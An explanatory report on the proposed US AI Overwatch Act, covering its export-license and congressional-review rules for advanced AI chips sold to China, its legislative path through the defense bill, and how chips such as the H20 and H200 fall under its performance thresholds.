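# The AI Overwatch Act: Licenses, Congressional Review and Sales Bans for Advanced AI Chips

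## What is the AI Overwatch Act, and which export rules would it change?

The AI Overwatch Act is a bill in the US Congress that would restrict sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China, Russia and a few other countries. Companies would need a license for every such sale. The Commerce Department would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice before granting a license, and it would have to refuse all licenses for the most powerful chips. As of December 6, 2026, the bill is not law. Leaders of both chambers have agreed to attach a version of it to the annual defense bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The final text had not appeared as of December 4.

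The AI Overwatch Act has several versions. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first, the US House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025), on December 18, 2025 (the "introduced text"). His committee adopted a substitute on January 21, 2026 (the "committee text"). Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and five colleagues introduced the US Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) on April 30, 2026 (the "Senate bill"). In all three, the "countries of concern" include China (with Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia.

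### What the chips do

Most of the chips at issue are graphics processing units (GPUs), which the American companies Nvidia and AMD design for data centers. An AI model consists largely of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the chips combine the weights with text, images or other data in numerical form, measure how far the result is from the right answer, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat this over vast datasets. Running the trained model, which engineers call inference, requires the same kind of arithmetic each time someone uses the model, but the weights stay fixed. GPUs suit both tasks because they perform thousands of small calculations at once.

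A chip's usefulness depends on both how fast it calculates and how fast it fetches a model's weights from memory. In inference, the fetching often takes longer than the arithmetic, so the export rules now include measures of both. Total processing performance (TPP) combines the number of operations per second with the bit length of the numbers used. Memory bandwidth is the amount of data, in gigabytes per second, that can move between the chip and its memory.

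A US license matters to a Chinese AI company because it has few other sources of advanced chips. Khawam (2026) explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that American companies control the design of advanced chips, TSMC in Taiwan and other US partners control their manufacture, and US, Japanese and Dutch companies control the production of the machines that chip factories need. China's chipmakers lag in design and cannot make nearly as many advanced chips as Chinese AI developers want.

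### Exports, licenses and the 2018 law

US export law still applies to a controlled item after it leaves the country, and the bill covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. If Nvidia ships a GPU from California to Shanghai, that is an export. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, as when a dealer in Malaysia sends a US-controlled GPU to Shanghai. An in-country transfer happens when a chip stays in one foreign country but goes to a different user or use, as when one Shanghai company sells it to another.

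An export license is the government's permission to export particular goods, in a set quantity, to a particular buyer, under stated conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, grants or refuses it. Under a "presumption of denial", BIS refuses the license unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. Under "case-by-case review", it weighs each application on its facts. Much of the argument over chips since 2025 has been about which of these two standards BIS should use. BIS can switch between them without changing which sales need a license.

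Congress gave BIS that freedom. The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce, and Congress has delegated much of the work on exports to the executive branch through four comprehensive statutes since 1949. These statutes cover "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The current one is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which became law as part of an annual defense bill. Section 1753 lets the executive branch regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers. Section 1754 lets BIS keep a list of controlled items, require licenses for them, prohibit unauthorized shipments, and take any other necessary step that the law does not forbid.

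Section 1762, the provision that matters most in the present dispute, exempts BIS from the usual requirements to publish a proposed rule, invite public comment and delay the rule's effective date. BIS can therefore change its rules quickly. It filed its January 2026 rule on chip sales to China with the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on the afternoon of January 13, and the rule was in force on January 15.

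Each entry on the Commerce Control List, the list of controlled items, has a code called an Export Control Classification Number. The code for advanced AI chips is 3A090. The 3 stands for electronics, the A for equipment and components, and the remaining digits identify the entry. A related code, 4A090, covers computers that contain such chips. A manufacturer checks its product against the entry's technical description, and if the product fits, the license rules for that entry apply. BIS writes these descriptions and can change them.

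### US policy from 2022 to 2025

BIS created entry 3A090 in October 2022, when it first put broad controls on advanced AI chips for China. The entry originally covered only chips that both computed quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions for the Chinese market that kept most of the computing speed but had slower connections. In October 2023 BIS replaced the connection test with thresholds based on TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by the relevant area of the chip in square millimeters. This change brought the A800 and H800 under the entry. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose processing performance was below the new thresholds but whose fast memory kept it useful for inference.

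In April 2025, the second Trump administration announced a ban on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, then reversed it in July. Congress did not vote on either decision. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, and that AMD could sell its comparable MI325X. In return, the US government would take a 25 percent cut.

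Khawam calls this a break with a long-standing US position that national security controls are not negotiable. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, argued for the administration that the United States keeps some leverage over Chinese developers if they build on American chips, whereas a strict ban gives the market and its revenue to Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), argued in a BIS press release that sales of the H200 "under controlled conditions will strengthen the American technology ecosystem." Mast filed his bill ten days after Trump's announcement. According to Bloomberg Government's *Congress Revisits Export Curbs After Trump's H200 Approval* (2025), the draft would have given Congress oversight of every chip at or above the level of the H20.

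### The H200 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) carried out the President's decision in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the "H200 rule". The rule keeps the license requirement but moves some applications from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if several conditions are met.

The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS names the H200 and the MI325X as examples that qualify. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are one generation newer, do not qualify. The chip must also have been on commercial sale in the United States when BIS published the rule.

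Only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau get the easier review. Reexports, shipments from other countries and in-country transfers still face a presumption of denial, as Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out, and so do sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The easier review therefore doesn't cover H200s that a Chinese firm wants for a data center in Singapore.

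BIS also capped the total quantity of each product that can go to China and Macau at 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to U.S. customers for use in the United States. The rule's introduction measures this in shipments and the regulation itself measures it in TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single product of fixed performance. The count runs from the product's first commercial shipment in the United States to the date of the license application. A company that had sold a million units of a chip in the United States could send up to half a million to China, and the allowance would grow with further domestic sales, while a chip with no U.S. customers would have no allowance. Khawam estimates the cap at nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips.

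The applicant has to certify that the sales will not delay any order from an American customer, and that they will not divert factory capacity from chips for the American market. The other certifications concern the buyer:

- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles, and nobody whom the export rules bar on such grounds will get remote access to them.
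- The buyer has "Know Your Customer" procedures, meaning checks on who its own customers are. The applicant must describe these to BIS, along with the physical security of the site.
- If the buyer rents out computing power over the internet, the applicant lists the intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. The buyer may not pass the weights of a model trained on the chips to any user whom the license application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.

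Before each shipment leaves the country, an independent laboratory must confirm that the chips match the specifications in the application. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and have no financial stake in any party to the sale. It may test a sample it picks from the batch. If an applicant neither supplies the certifications nor commits to supplying them before export, the presumption of denial applies.

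Most of this depends on information the exporter gets from its Chinese customer. BIS promises to check the certifications routinely, using whatever methods it considers appropriate, but critics doubt that anyone can verify them once the chips are in China. BIS expected the rule to add about 100 license applications a year. The trade has been small, and by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under license, Faisal reports.

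### The 25 percent charge

The H200 rule does not include the government's 25 percent share. According to a legal analysis on JD Supra, Trump announced the share as a fee in December 2025, and the administration then imposed it as an import tariff through a separate action under Section 232, a trade law provision that lets the president restrict or tax imports on national security grounds. The tariff applies to chips bound for China because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and the H200 rule requires them to be tested in the United States and exported from there. The tariff is due when the chips enter the country. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and Khawam notes that critics have questioned whether the charge is legal. Mast's bill, as introduced, does not address the charge.

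### What the bill would change

BIS set all these limits itself, and it can change them with a rule that takes effect the day it is published, without public comment or a vote in Congress. It could raise the 21,000 threshold far enough to admit Blackwell chips, or go back to refusing H200 exports. The April and July reversals on the H20 are typical of how quickly the policy can change.

The AI Overwatch Act would write the limits into the Export Control Reform Act as a new section 1758A. Under the Senate bill, BIS would have to deny every license to a country of concern for chips at or above 21,000, a figure taken from the H200 rule. Today BIS applies a presumption of denial, which it may set aside or repeal. BIS would still decide on licenses for chips like the H200, but it would have to justify its decisions to Congress in advance. Certification would also shift from the exporter, who makes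 promises to BIS under the H200 rule, to the Under Secretary. Before approving a license, the Under Secretary would certify to two congressional committees that the sale would not support the Chinese military or harm supply to American buyers.

The Senate bill would also fix the method of calculating TPP as it stood on January 1, 2026, and bar BIS from changing the bill's technical thresholds until 24 months after the Commerce Department sends Congress a national AI strategy. The introduced text set that period at 18 months. BIS could not exempt a chip by deleting it from entry 3A090, because the bill's own numerical thresholds apply regardless of what the Commerce Control List contains.

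Banks presents the Act as support for the President. The Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes it as "codifying the Trump Administration's current export controls" in the H200 rule. That is close to accurate for the ban on the top chips, since BIS already refuses them as a matter of policy. It is less accurate for the rest, because the H200 rule doesn't require notice to Congress, and the Senate bill as introduced would also cancel existing licenses for covered chips and freeze new ones until two weeks after the strategy arrived.

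How long the ban would bind BIS depends on the version. The committee text would have kept Blackwell chips from China for at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026). The version Banks secured in the Senate's defense bill in July 2026 has an 18-month ban.

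## How did the bill reach the annual defense bill, and who backed or opposed it?

Senator Banks had tried once before to restrict chip sales through the defense bill. In 2025 he sponsored the GAIN AI Act (Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence), which would have required chipmakers to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China or other countries of concern. The Senate passed it, but Congress left it out of the final law.

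### The GAIN AI Act and Meeks's ban

Sponsors like to attach their bills to the defense bill because it nearly always becomes law. Faisal notes that Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. A president who dislikes one provision must either accept it or veto the whole bill, including military pay. The House and Senate each write a version, and senior members then negotiate a common text that both chambers must approve. Negotiators can drop a provision without anyone voting against it.

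The Senate passed GAIN AI in October 2025 as part of its version of the defense bill, with support from members of both parties. The final text omitted it after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it, according to Khawam. On December 3, 2025, as negotiators were finishing their work, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was in Washington, where he met President Trump and then met privately with Republican members of the Senate Banking Committee (Fortune, 2025). In a news story reposted by the blog Spiegelstuff (2025), Huang called the omission wise and described GAIN AI as "even more detrimental to the United States than the AI diffusion act." He apparently meant a Biden administration plan to cap chip sales to most of the world, which the Trump administration had rescinded in May.

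The Senate approved the final defense bill 77 to 20 on December 17, and Trump signed it on December 18, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025). Mast introduced the AI Overwatch Act the same day Trump signed the defense bill.

Part of GAIN AI survived in another form. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) carries a statement in which Banks says the core principles of the H200 rule came from GAIN AI. The rule's certification about American orders is the closest match to GAIN AI, though it gives American buyers no right of first refusal.

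In December 2025, Representative Gregory Meeks of New York, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced a stricter alternative to Mast's bill, the RESTRICT Act. It would have banned sales of the most advanced AI chips, including the H200, to countries of concern, overturning Trump's decision of December 8. Mast's bill would have let H200 sales go ahead after notice to Congress, unless Congress passed a law to stop them. As chairman, Mast controlled the committee's agenda, and the committee had not considered Meeks's bill when it took up Mast's in January.

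### The January 21 committee vote

The committee debated and amended the bill at a markup on January 21, 2026. Mast opened with a substitute, a complete replacement for the introduced text, and the committee adopted it without objection. He said he had based it partly on "technical assistance" from the Trump administration, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. Agencies often give such help on bills they don't support, so it does not amount to an endorsement. One result of the assistance was a provision that let the White House add countries to the restricted list, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

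The substitute also contained the concession that won over the Democrats, a two-year ban on "restricted" chips such as Nvidia's Blackwells. Meeks applauded the ban, which Axios describes as part of a bipartisan agreement. He told the committee that he would have preferred a direct ban on the H200 as well, but that the bill would at least delay those sales and let Congress review them.

The committee then approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted no, and neither explained his vote at the meeting. Darrell Issa, a California Republican, voted "present", which records attendance without taking a side.

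Issa argued that the bill would begin to turn Congress into a regulator, and said that "Congress is not a good regulator." He wanted Mast to revise the text with the administration and suggested moving the congressional review to the start of the license process so that it would not hold up chip production.

Despite the lopsided vote, committee members disagreed about the H200. Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, proposed a "sense of Congress" section, a formal statement of opinion with no legal force, saying that selling H200s to China endangers national security. The committee rejected it along party lines. Mast objected that it would disregard the security conditions his bill placed on sales. Republicans were willing to ban chips that Trump had not approved for China and to require notice about those he had, but they would not formally oppose his decision.

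Mast's case for the bill was that Congress should review sales of advanced chips, as it has reviewed major foreign arms sales since 1976, because armies can use the chips. He told the committee that if the chips were only for video games, Huang could sell as many as he liked to anyone, "but this is not about kids playing Halo on their televisions."

### Sacks and the social media campaign

David Sacks was the bill's most prominent opponent in the administration. In the week before the markup, he shared a post on X arguing that the bill "handicaps Trump's ability to strategically position the USA favorably against China," and added, "Correct." The post also alleged that former Obama and Biden staff members and Republican critics of Trump were orchestrating the bill.

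Mast replied publicly that Sacks was free to advise the President to sell H200s to China, and that he himself advised the opposite. He also presented the bill as support for Trump's existing limits on the most advanced chips. Both positions fit the committee text, which would ban Blackwell sales but not H200 sales.

Like Sacks, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on X, among them Laura Loomer, Brad Parscale and Ryan Fournier. Their very similar posts appeared over two days shortly before the markup. Khawam describes the pattern, which the publication Model Republic had documented. The posts shared phrases and arguments, and two had the same typing error, a lowercase L in place of the capital I in "AI", which suggests that both writers copied from a common source. Several posts claimed that the bill would let the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, "greenlight" chip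 sales to China. The bill gives no individual member that power. Congress could only block a sale, and only by a measure that passed both chambers and became law.

The evidence for coordination is therefore fairly strong, but the evidence about who paid, if anyone did, is weak. Model Republic found that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously organized paid political posts without disclosure, but it did not identify a funder. It noted that Huang had publicly opposed the bill and that Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars, but those facts establish only a motive. Nvidia has not confirmed any connection to the campaign.

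Some of the bill's supporters went well beyond this evidence. On X, Mast accused Huang, Nvidia and their "paid minions" of fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies. At the markup, Representative Warren Davidson of Ohio blamed influencers acting for "foreign governments and corporate lobbyists", and Bill Huizenga of Michigan said people were being paid to hold these opinions. Neither Roll Call nor Axios reports any proof from Davidson or Huizenga.

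The campaign did not stop the committee from advancing the bill, but it could still have hurt the bill's chances on the House floor, where Majority Leader Steve Scalise has great influence over which bills get a vote. Scalise had taken no position on the bill at the time of the markup, according to Axios.

### Supporters outside Congress

The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026) lists endorsements from five organizations: FDD Action, the lobbying arm of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish foreign policy institute; American Compass, a conservative economic policy group; Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation; the American Security Fund; and Exiger, which sells supply chain software. The committee calls them "industry groups", but none is a chipmaker.

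Conservative endorsements were useful to Mast because the online attacks portrayed the bill as a Democratic project. American Compass called the bill "how America First policy looks." Before the vote, Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the committee's Republicans a fact sheet arguing that the bill would advance Trump's own AI plan by speeding up exports to allies. The fact sheet also cited Chinese admissions that China cannot beat the United States in AI without better chips.

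The bill had 15 cosponsors by then. They included the Republican chairmen of two other House committees, John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China and Rick Crawford of the Intelligence Committee.

The technology industry split partly along commercial lines. Nvidia and AMD earn money from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has compared selling such chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Khawam cites the remark as an example of support for export restrictions among leading AI laboratories, and points out that those laboratories would gain from weaker Chinese competition.

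### From the Senate bill to the defense bill

Banks, a conservative Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and one of the Senate's best-known progressives, announced early in 2026 that they would introduce a Senate companion to Mast's bill. Banks filed it on April 30. Warren is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls.

In a 2026 statement on the Senate Banking Committee website, Warren also criticized Nvidia's Huang for attending a private dinner with Republican senators after he had declined to testify at a public hearing on AI. She asked whether he had been lobbying them to kill the chip bills. Her statement doesn't prove that he lobbied against the 2026 bills, but he had argued openly against GAIN AI.

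In June, Mast proposed an amendment to add his Act to the House's defense bill. In July, the senators in charge of the Senate's defense bill put the AI Overwatch Act into their manager's amendment, a package of changes that a bill's managers assemble for the floor. They also included two related measures: the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips abroad, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking machines. Sen. Jim Banks announced the decision on July 15. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news article that his office reposted, presents the decision as a sign of broad support among senior senators.

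To get there, the Act's supporters had accepted the shorter, 18-month ban on the most powerful chips. The same article reports "significant opposition in the tech industry" to all three measures and that the administration had not taken a public position on any of them.

China's government denounced the chip measures as a threat to global supply chains, Chow (2026) reported that week in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

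The Act's inclusion in the package did not mean that the Senate had approved it. On July 14, Senate Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and their opposition to the war in Iran. Their objections were unrelated to chips, but they kept the Act from a vote. In mid-October the full Senate still appeared not to have passed its own version. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, compared the House-passed bill with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. GAIN AI had gone further at the same stage a year earlier, since the full Senate had passed it.

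The House approved its defense bill, H.R. 8800, by 216 votes to 212 on July 22 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). Most Democrats voted no because of the Iran war. It is unclear whether the version that passed contains Mast's amendment. Banks's announcement and the July reports of the Act's inclusion concern the Senate's bill. Mike Rogers, the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, called the vote "just a single step in a long process" (Breaking Defense, 2026, *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate*). The negotiators who write the final text can include provisions that only one chamber or neither has passed, and they can also remove provisions.

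Nvidia and AMD seem to have focused on that last possibility. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that in late September the two companies were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions. The article appeared in Auton AI News, a minor outlet, but its account fits what Nvidia did about GAIN AI a year before.

### The Nvidia controversy

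In early November 2026, news emerged that Jensen Huang had had a relationship with Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. She is suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, and the US government has investigated Megaspeed. Jensen Huang later testified that he never had any indication of such ties and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal*. He resigned in November and returned to his post 11 days later.

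The Straits Times' *Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access* (2026) reported on November 10 that, within days of the first reports, lawmakers and advocates said Congress had become more likely to pass the chip measures. Two weeks later, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) described many Republicans as signaling support for tighter controls.

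These are statements of intent, and it is hard to tell how many votes the affair changed. The Act already had wide support. In January, 42 of the 45 members who took part in the committee vote backed it, and the managers of the Senate's defense bill also supported it. The affair may have done more to weaken Nvidia's lobbying than to win the Act new supporters. In 2025, Huang could meet senators privately and argue that a chip bill would hurt the country. By December 2026, members of both parties were questioning him about his judgment, first for more than 11 hours behind closed doors in the House and then on national television.

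### The December 3 hearing and Scott's endorsement

Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, publicly supported the chip measures "for the first time" on the morning of December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). House and Senate leaders had already agreed to put the three measures into the defense bill, and Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to Faisal. His approval mattered because export controls fall under his committee, and negotiators on the defense bill usually seek the consent of the chairman responsible for a subject.

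Scott gave his approval shortly before opening the hearing at which Huang testified. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records his opening statement, in which he complained of smuggling, middlemen in third countries, and Chinese developers who use American chips remotely in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If advanced chips were reaching China, he said, "that door must be slammed shut." Warren, who backs all three measures, asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk to increase Nvidia's profits.

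Huang told Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules and expressed "great confidence" that its customers do not send chips to China. His admission supports the Chip Security Act more directly than the AI Overwatch Act, because smugglers do not apply for licenses.

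Huang's exchange with Banks bore most directly on the legislation. Banks told him that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN AI, "and now you're saying you're for it?" Huang answered that he did not recall the comment, Faisal reports. Banks's question suggests that Nvidia has softened its public position, but Huang's answer doesn't commit the company to supporting the AI Overwatch Act. Nvidia may also have less business in China to defend than a year earlier. It has told investors to expect no revenue from the country, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter.

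Banks later told CNN that he saw "inconsistencies" in the testimony and that there was a good chance Huang had lied to the Senate (Parks, 2026, *GOP Sen. Jim Banks says 'good chance' Jensen Huang lied to Senate*), though nobody has established that Huang lied.

The committee also authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he failed to appear at a hearing on December 17. Lutnick, whose department would carry out the Act, wrote on X that he would attend.

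### Trump's position

Trump's own view of the Act is unclear. The White House resisted GAIN AI in 2025, Sacks opposed Mast's bill in January 2026, and the administration said nothing publicly when the Act entered the Senate's defense bill in July. Banks and Mast both say the Act would put Trump's policy into law, but that is their description, not the President's. Trump has supported Huang personally. Huang testified that the President called him twice during his absence from Nvidia, and that Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the company's board about his return.

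Trump would find it hard to reject the Act as part of the defense bill, even if he opposed it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026) that Trump wants more defense spending and money for the war in Iran. West argued that almost anything in the defense bill is something "Trump is going to have to sign." In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave a chance of up to 65 percent that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He expected a bargain in which Trump got Huang back at Nvidia and Congress got more control over chip exports. His estimate is an informed guess from someone who campaigns on the issue, and it does not apply to the AI Overwatch Act alone.

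West's argument has a weak point, because a dispute over the defense bill could also hold up the chip provisions. Earlier in 2026, Trump said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. In July the House adopted a procedure to attach that measure to its defense bill before sending the bill to the Senate, where Republican leaders said they lacked the votes to pass the measure.

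A veto would also be hard to override if the final vote looked like the one in July. An override takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The House bill got 216 of 428 votes in July, 70 short of the 286 that an override would have needed. The final version of the previous year's defense bill got 77 of 97 votes in the Senate, well over two-thirds.

### Where the bill stands on December 6, 2026

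Neither chamber has approved a final defense bill that contains the AI Overwatch Act. The strongest evidence that the act will be included is the leaders' agreement Bloomberg reported. The agreed version reportedly keeps the 18-month ban and the 30-day review.

The agreed text is still unpublished. The House Armed Services Committee's official page for the bill, *FY27 NDAA Resources*, lists the House's own texts but no compromise with the Senate. Bloomberg expected the leaders to release the full defense package within days. Both chambers must then pass the same text and send it to Trump. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the defense bill has not passed by then, it expires along with Mast's and Banks's separate bills, and supporters would have to introduce the Act again.

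## Which chips count as covered?

Almost everything in the AI Overwatch Act depends on how it defines "covered integrated circuit". Only BIS's own rules would apply to chips outside that definition.

A product is covered if it falls under one of the control numbers that BIS uses for AI chips or reaches one of several numerical thresholds for computing performance or bandwidth. The thresholds are identical in the introduced text, the Senate bill and the amendment that Mast proposed to the House's defense bill in June 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The drafts differ mainly in what they exclude.

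In September 2025, a Senate text printed in the Congressional Record (2025), with the same American-buyers-first rule as the GAIN AI Act, declared it US policy to deny licenses for chips with a TPP of 4,800 or above. The AI Overwatch Act keeps the 4,800 figure, but it would require a license and notice to Congress for chips that were already on the market and reach that level, and BIS could still approve the sale.

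### Products under BIS's control numbers

The bill covers any "integrated circuit, computer, or other product" classified under 3A090, 4A090 or "related" numbers. It does not list the related numbers, but BIS uses numbers ending in ".z" for products that match the description of an advanced AI chip or computer but are classified elsewhere on the Commerce Control List because of another feature. Of these, the bill names only 5A002.z, which covers products with encryption functions. A server full of AI chips that also encrypts data may fall under 5A002.z instead of 4A090. Naming 5A002.z makes it harder for a seller to argue that encryption takes the server outside the Act.

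Since December 2024, entry 3A090 has also covered high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor in most AI accelerators, when manufacturers sell the stacks separately. The bill extends to any "other product" under 3A090, so a memory maker selling separate HBM stacks to a Chinese chip designer would apparently face the same congressional notice requirement as Nvidia.

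The bill freezes the method of calculating TPP but not the contents of 3A090, so any products BIS later added to the entry would be covered automatically.

### The numerical tests

A chip with at least one digital processing unit is covered if it has any of the following:

- a TPP of 4,800 or more;
- a TPP of 2,400 or more and a performance density of 1.6 or more;
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a performance density of 3.2 or more;
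- at least 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory (DRAM) bandwidth, at least 1,100 of interconnect bandwidth, or at least 1,700 of the two combined.

BIS adopted the performance figures in October 2023, and they are still in 3A090. The bandwidth figures, which are not in 3A090, match the limits that Intel described to its Chinese customers in April 2025, when the administration stopped sales of the H20, according to a Financial Times report from that month. BIS had imposed those limits through letters to individual companies, without publishing a rule, and the bill would put them into law.

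### How to calculate TPP and density

Entry 3A090 has this formula for total processing performance:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical maximum number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C). AI models consist mostly of this arithmetic. Manufacturers conventionally count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, which is why the formula includes a factor of 2 and 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the speed on the data sheet.

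The bit length is the number of bits in the larger input to the multiplication. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, and multiplying the speed by the bit length removes most of that difference. If a chip gets different results at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. The result for a chip with several processing units is the sum of the results for each unit.

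For example, Nvidia advertises that the H200 performs 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, but that speed assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half the multiplications when enough of the model's weights are zero. BIS counts only "dense" calculations, which skip nothing. The H200's dense speed is half as high, at 1,979 trillion operations per second, or 989.5 trillion multiply-accumulates.

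TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

At 16 bits the H200 does half as many operations per second as at 8 bits, so its TPP is the same. Using the throughput figure that assumes sparsity would give a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly place the H200 above 21,000, where the bill's outright ban begins.

Performance density is TPP divided by the "applicable die area" in square millimeters. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a chip package may contain several. The applicable area includes every logic die with non-planar transistors, the raised type that advanced factories use. Silicon with older, flat transistors does not count, so a manufacturer can't lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon to the package. The H200's main die measures 814 square millimeters.

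Performance density = 15,832 ÷ 814 = 19.4

BIS introduced the density measure to deal with smaller chips. Without it, a Chinese buyer could connect four chips with a TPP of 2,000 each instead of buying one with a TPP of 8,000. Small chips with a high density are efficient enough to make that worthwhile.

The 1.6 density threshold, however, makes almost no difference for a chip with a single die. Standard chipmaking machines cannot print a die larger than about 858 square millimeters, and a die of that size with a TPP of 2,400 has a density of 2.8. A modern single-die chip therefore becomes covered once its TPP reaches 2,400. Only a package with more than 1,500 square millimeters of silicon could reach a TPP of 2,400 and still have a density below 1.6.

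The thresholds apply to each chip separately. A server with eight chips of TPP 1,500 has a total TPP of 12,000, but it is not covered unless at least one of the chips meets a threshold. The bill also covers products that contain covered chips, so one such chip is enough for a server to be covered.

### Five chips compared

The table uses dense speeds. Manufacturers do not usually publish TPP or performance density, so those columns are calculated from the published speeds, or estimated where the speed or die area is an estimate.

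| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | What makes it covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 (calculated) | 2.9 (calculated) | 4,000 | Bandwidth only |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 (calculated) | 19.4 (calculated) | 4,800 | 3A090, TPP and bandwidth |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 (calculated) | About 8.7 (estimated) | 6,000 | 3A090, TPP and bandwidth |
| Nvidia B30A | About 30,000 (estimated) | About 37 (estimated) | About 4,000 (estimated) | 3A090, TPP and bandwidth |
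| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 (calculated) | About 22 (estimated) | Up to 8,000 | 3A090, TPP and bandwidth |

The B30A row is the least certain. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing the chip for China, with one die instead of the two in the B300, its top Blackwell chip, and about half the computing power. The estimates above are half the B300's figures. Even if they were off by several thousand TPP, the B30A would still be covered, because a TPP of 4,800 is enough.

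The MI325X's density depends on which of its dies count toward its area. AMD builds the chip from eight compute dies on top of four larger dies that handle memory and connections. All twelve have non-planar transistors, so all appear to count, for a total of roughly 2,400 square millimeters. The chip is covered either way, but counting only the compute dies would raise its density to close to 23, which is over the density limit for the outright ban.

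Four of the five chips have at least three times the TPP needed to count as covered. The bandwidth test matters only for the H20.

### Is the H20 covered?

The H20's TPP is 2,368, only 32 short of 2,400. If its die were 740 square millimeters or smaller, its density would be at least 3.2 and it would be covered. Its die is 814 square millimeters, the same as the H200's, because Nvidia reduced the chip's performance but kept the full-size silicon. The H20 therefore meets none of the three performance tests.

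The H20's memory bandwidth is 4,000 gigabytes per second, well above the threshold of 1,400. Its chip-to-chip connection runs at 900 gigabytes per second, below the threshold of 1,100. The combined total is 4,900, well above the threshold of 1,700, which the memory bandwidth alone would exceed. Khawam wrote that the H20 "likely falls outside" the processing thresholds but that the memory thresholds might still capture it, which Nvidia's figures confirm.

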